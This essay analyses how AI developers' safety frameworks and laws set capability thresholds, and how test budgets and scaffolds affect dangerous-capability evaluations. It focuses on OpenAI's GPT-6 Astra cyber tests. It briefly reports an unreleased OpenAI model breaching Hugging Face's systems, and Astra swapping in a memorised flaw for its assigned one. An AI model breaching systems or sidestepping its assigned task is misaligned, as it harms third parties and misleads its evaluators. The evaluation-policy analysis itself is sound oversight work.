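OpenAI's tests don't always use the baseline in its policy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models find errors in laboratory procedures. The test's threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. This shows that the model knows more than most experts about this kind of problem, but the policy's threshold concerns how much a novice gains over the tools of 2021, which the test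 doesn't measure.

The framework also commits OpenAI to testing with the best scaffolds available at the time and with a version of the model that rarely refuses. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The system card, from September, still applies the April 2025 conditions for Critical cybersecurity.

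### The evidence that Astra is Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The announcement cited several days of internal tests and expert assessments, but no scaffold, budget or score. OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

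The evidence published in September came from several kinds of test:

| Test | Reported conditions | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets based on software like OpenAI's own | Source code supplied | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| SRE-Bench: 262 compiled programs to analyse | No source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber: 226 tasks on real software and hardware | No public internet, run by Irregular | 86 solved | 34 solved |
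| A hardened browser | Source code, web access, up to 64 helper agents | Succeeded after 29 hours, then 12 more | Not reported |
| A hardened operating system | The same | Succeeded within 12 hours | Not reported |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI gives this result less weight because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol while writing far less text.

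The browser and operating system tests match the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. The scaffold was the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at its "Ultra" reasoning setting. Since Astra succeeded, it doesn't matter that a scaffold built for hacking might have done better.

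The system card gives the hours for these two tests but not the tokens or the cost. If all 64 helpers had worked throughout the browser test, they would have put in about 2,600 agent-hours. The real figure was probably much lower, but without the cost, readers can't tell whether a lone criminal could have afforded the attack.

In the browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The adaptation started from a working attack, so the total of 41 hours is a better measure of the effort than 12.

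Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest tasks. In Irregular's browser case, one of the browser's main defences was switched off for the test. The September evidence about hardened targets therefore comes from OpenAI's two tests. One of the threshold's conditions refers to "many" targets, so applying it to these two tests requires some extrapolation. The other condition, a new kind of attack carried out from a general goal, doesn't specify a number of targets. AISI's Zero Energy result in December added outside evidence for the rating.

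OpenAI does not report Sol attempting the browser or the operating system. This doesn't matter for Astra's rating, because the threshold is absolute, but it does for Sol's. OpenAI had rated Sol's generation below Critical, and a fair check of that rating would give Sol the same 64 helpers and 41 hours. Sol's much lower scores on the other tests suggest it would probably have failed, but don't establish it.

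### Anthropic's thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic covers that risk in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet California's legal requirements.

The policy's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is relative, and it is unusually specific about the comparison. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns "significantly" helping people with basic technical training, has no baseline date.

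One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to double the rate of progress, but Anthropic deliberately doesn't measure this purely against what would have happened without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its previous speed without AI tools, but stays at the same speed with them. AI has doubled the rate relative to that counterfactual, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. This is a sensible way to detect acceleration, but it would be a poor measure of how much AI helps researchers.

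Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific. The first version of the policy specified, for example, spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer below a threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced these details with a general duty to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods can go out of date. The current version drops that duty too. Anthropic now promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its reasoning in regular risk reports.

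A written rule doesn't guarantee thorough testing either. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought this was unlikely to have hidden much capability. By February 2026, it found that confidently ruling out one of its automated research thresholds was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

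### Google's thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, defines its main thresholds as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a main threshold. Google tries to test each model with suitable scaffolds and computing power so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it.

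Google acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than its own evaluators do, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder than Google does. This exception seems reasonable but would not work for hacking, where a government might spend more on a single target than Google spends on the whole evaluation.

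Google uses a moving baseline later, when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. It considers, among other things, whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, Google thinks its own release probably adds little risk. The ratchet objection applies here, since each company can cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

Anthropic allows similar reasoning, with conditions. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little risk its own models add, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain the benefits of going ahead. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little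 to the total. Readers then learn about both absolute and added risk, though Anthropic still makes the comparison itself.

These differences are common across the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven company policies with provisions on elicitation, compared with 12 on accountability.

### Europe's rules on elicitation

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York. Companies have in turn written separate documents for regulators, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers for hacking.

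The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on testing. Companies sign it voluntarily, and following it is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, developers must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, including suitable scaffolds, tools and compute. They must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools they expect ordinary users to have. They must also give their evaluators enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

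This covers most of the ways a new system can look weaker than it is. But the Code doesn't specify the size of the budget, and the right size depends on who might misuse the model.

The Code also lets a developer do less work on a new model that is at least as safe as a reference model, an earlier model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. Under-testing can make this condition easier to meet. Suppose both models would score 40% with 2 million tokens, but with 10 million the new one would reach 60% and the old one only 45%. A quick test at 2 million tokens would show no difference, while comparing the models at several token budgets would reveal the gap.

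The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually be one of the developer's own. This makes equal test conditions easier to arrange than with a competitor's model.

### American law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, but lets them choose the thresholds and testing methods.

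The law's definition of catastrophic risk contains a baseline. It excludes risks from information that a model provides if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A textbook or website counts as such a source, but another company's chatbot doesn't, so a developer can't exclude a risk just because an earlier model already provides the same information. The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that breaks into a network itself.

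Another exclusion is relevant to scaffolds because it covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software without materially contributing to it. Whether a model materially contributed could be hard to judge. In the Incalmo experiments, for example, the model directed the attacks but hand-written code supplied the exploits. Testing the same toolkit with a much weaker model, or with a simple program that picks actions at random, would help show how much the model contributed.

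The hacking part of the definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that makes human hackers ten times as productive might fall outside it. AI Lab Watch found the same weakness in OpenAI's High level.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous when someone combined it with other software or ran it with more computing power. The law would therefore have covered scaffolds and compute budgets directly. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's approach. At the federal level, NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests is voluntary.

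### Missed thresholds and false crossings

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for a new system under either of two rules. The absolute rule applies if the system succeeds in at least 50% of attacks. The relative rule applies if it beats the best existing alternative by at least 20 points. With thorough testing, the new system would score 60% and the alternative 45%. The table shows what happens if evaluators test one or both systems with too small a budget, which in this example lowers a score by 20 points.

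| Testing | New system | Baseline | Difference | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both thorough | 60% | 45% | 15 points | Crossed | Not crossed |
| New system under-tested | 40% | 45% | −5 points | Missed | Not crossed |
| Baseline under-tested | 60% | 25% | 35 points | Crossed | False crossing |
| Both under-tested | 40% | 25% | 15 points | Missed | Not crossed |

Under-testing the new system can also make it appear to fall short of a relative threshold that it actually meets. If the true baseline were 30%, the true difference would be 30 points, but the small budget would reduce the measured difference to 10. Under-testing the baseline never affects the absolute rule. In the last row, the relative rule gives the right answer only because the two errors happen to be the same size.

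A regulator has good reason to treat the errors differently. Let *q* be the probability that a system really is over the threshold, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of imposing safeguards unnecessarily. Requiring safeguards has the lower expected cost if *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, or

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a crossed threshold is 19 times as bad as wrongly declaring one crossed, the regulator should act once the probability of a crossing passes 5%. OpenAI followed the same logic in August when it restricted work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

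False crossings still have downsides. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. Safeguards can increase the total risk if they keep a useful tool from defenders without stopping attackers, who already have an equally good one.

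Wrongly concluding that a system has crossed a threshold mostly harms the company, through delays and lost customers, while missing a real crossing mostly harms the public. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore want stronger evidence before it acts than a regulator would. This is one reason to have an outside evaluator choose the new system's scaffold and budget.

The errors also differ in how easily a company can correct them. It can relax safeguards after further tests. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company can add safeguards, although some harm may already have happened. It can't add them to an open-weight model after release, so the case for acting on weak evidence is strongest before an open release.

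### Testing at the limit of what an attacker could afford

The strongest reason to test with a very large budget is that attackers choose their own budgets. An evaluator who stops at $10 per attempt learns little about what someone willing to spend $50,000 could do. Attackers also have months after a release to improve their scaffolds, while evaluators may have only weeks before it. A low score at the largest plausible budget is much better evidence that the model is safe than a low score at a small budget.

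The objection is that almost any model looks dangerous if the budget is large enough. Suppose an older model succeeds in 0.05% of attempts at a difficult attack and a new one succeeds in 0.1%. Each attempt costs $10, attempts are independent, and attackers can retry as often as they like and recognise a success.

| Attacker's budget | Older model | New model | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
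| $1,000 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 4.6 points |
| $10,000 | 39.4% | 63.2% | 23.9 points |
| $50,000 | 91.8% | 99.3% | 7.5 points |

With a budget of $50,000, both models score far above an absolute threshold of 50%, even though each fails at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts. A regulator who tested only at that budget would require the same safeguards for both models and for many weaker ones. Developers could reasonably complain that the threshold no longer distinguished between models.

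A relative threshold has the opposite problem. With a limit of 20 points, the new model crosses the threshold at a budget of $10,000 but not at $50,000, because the older model also succeeds nearly every time at the larger budget. Testing only at the largest budget would hide the new model's effect on attackers with less money, who are more common.

This objection is a good reason not to use one enormous budget for every decision, but it isn't a reason to skip the test. If the assumptions hold, the high scores at $50,000 are correct, and an attacker with that much money could succeed with either model. Where a live target limits retries, the test should include that limit rather than a smaller budget unrelated to the attacker.

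Evaluators can instead test with a moderate budget, which costs less, and lower the threshold to allow for what attackers might add. If they think better scaffolds and more tokens could add 20 percentage points, they can act at 30% instead of 50%. Google's alert thresholds and Anthropic's old sixfold buffer follow this approach. The allowance is hard to estimate because a scaffold's effect varies widely between models. Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to set one with confidence.

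A threshold that specifies the attacker avoids much of this difficulty, because the evaluator can then test at that attacker's budget and give the baseline the same budget. Anthropic's definition for new chemical and biological weapons comes close to specifying one. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels don't specify a budget, so an attack that costs $200 and one that costs $2 million count equally toward the Critical level.
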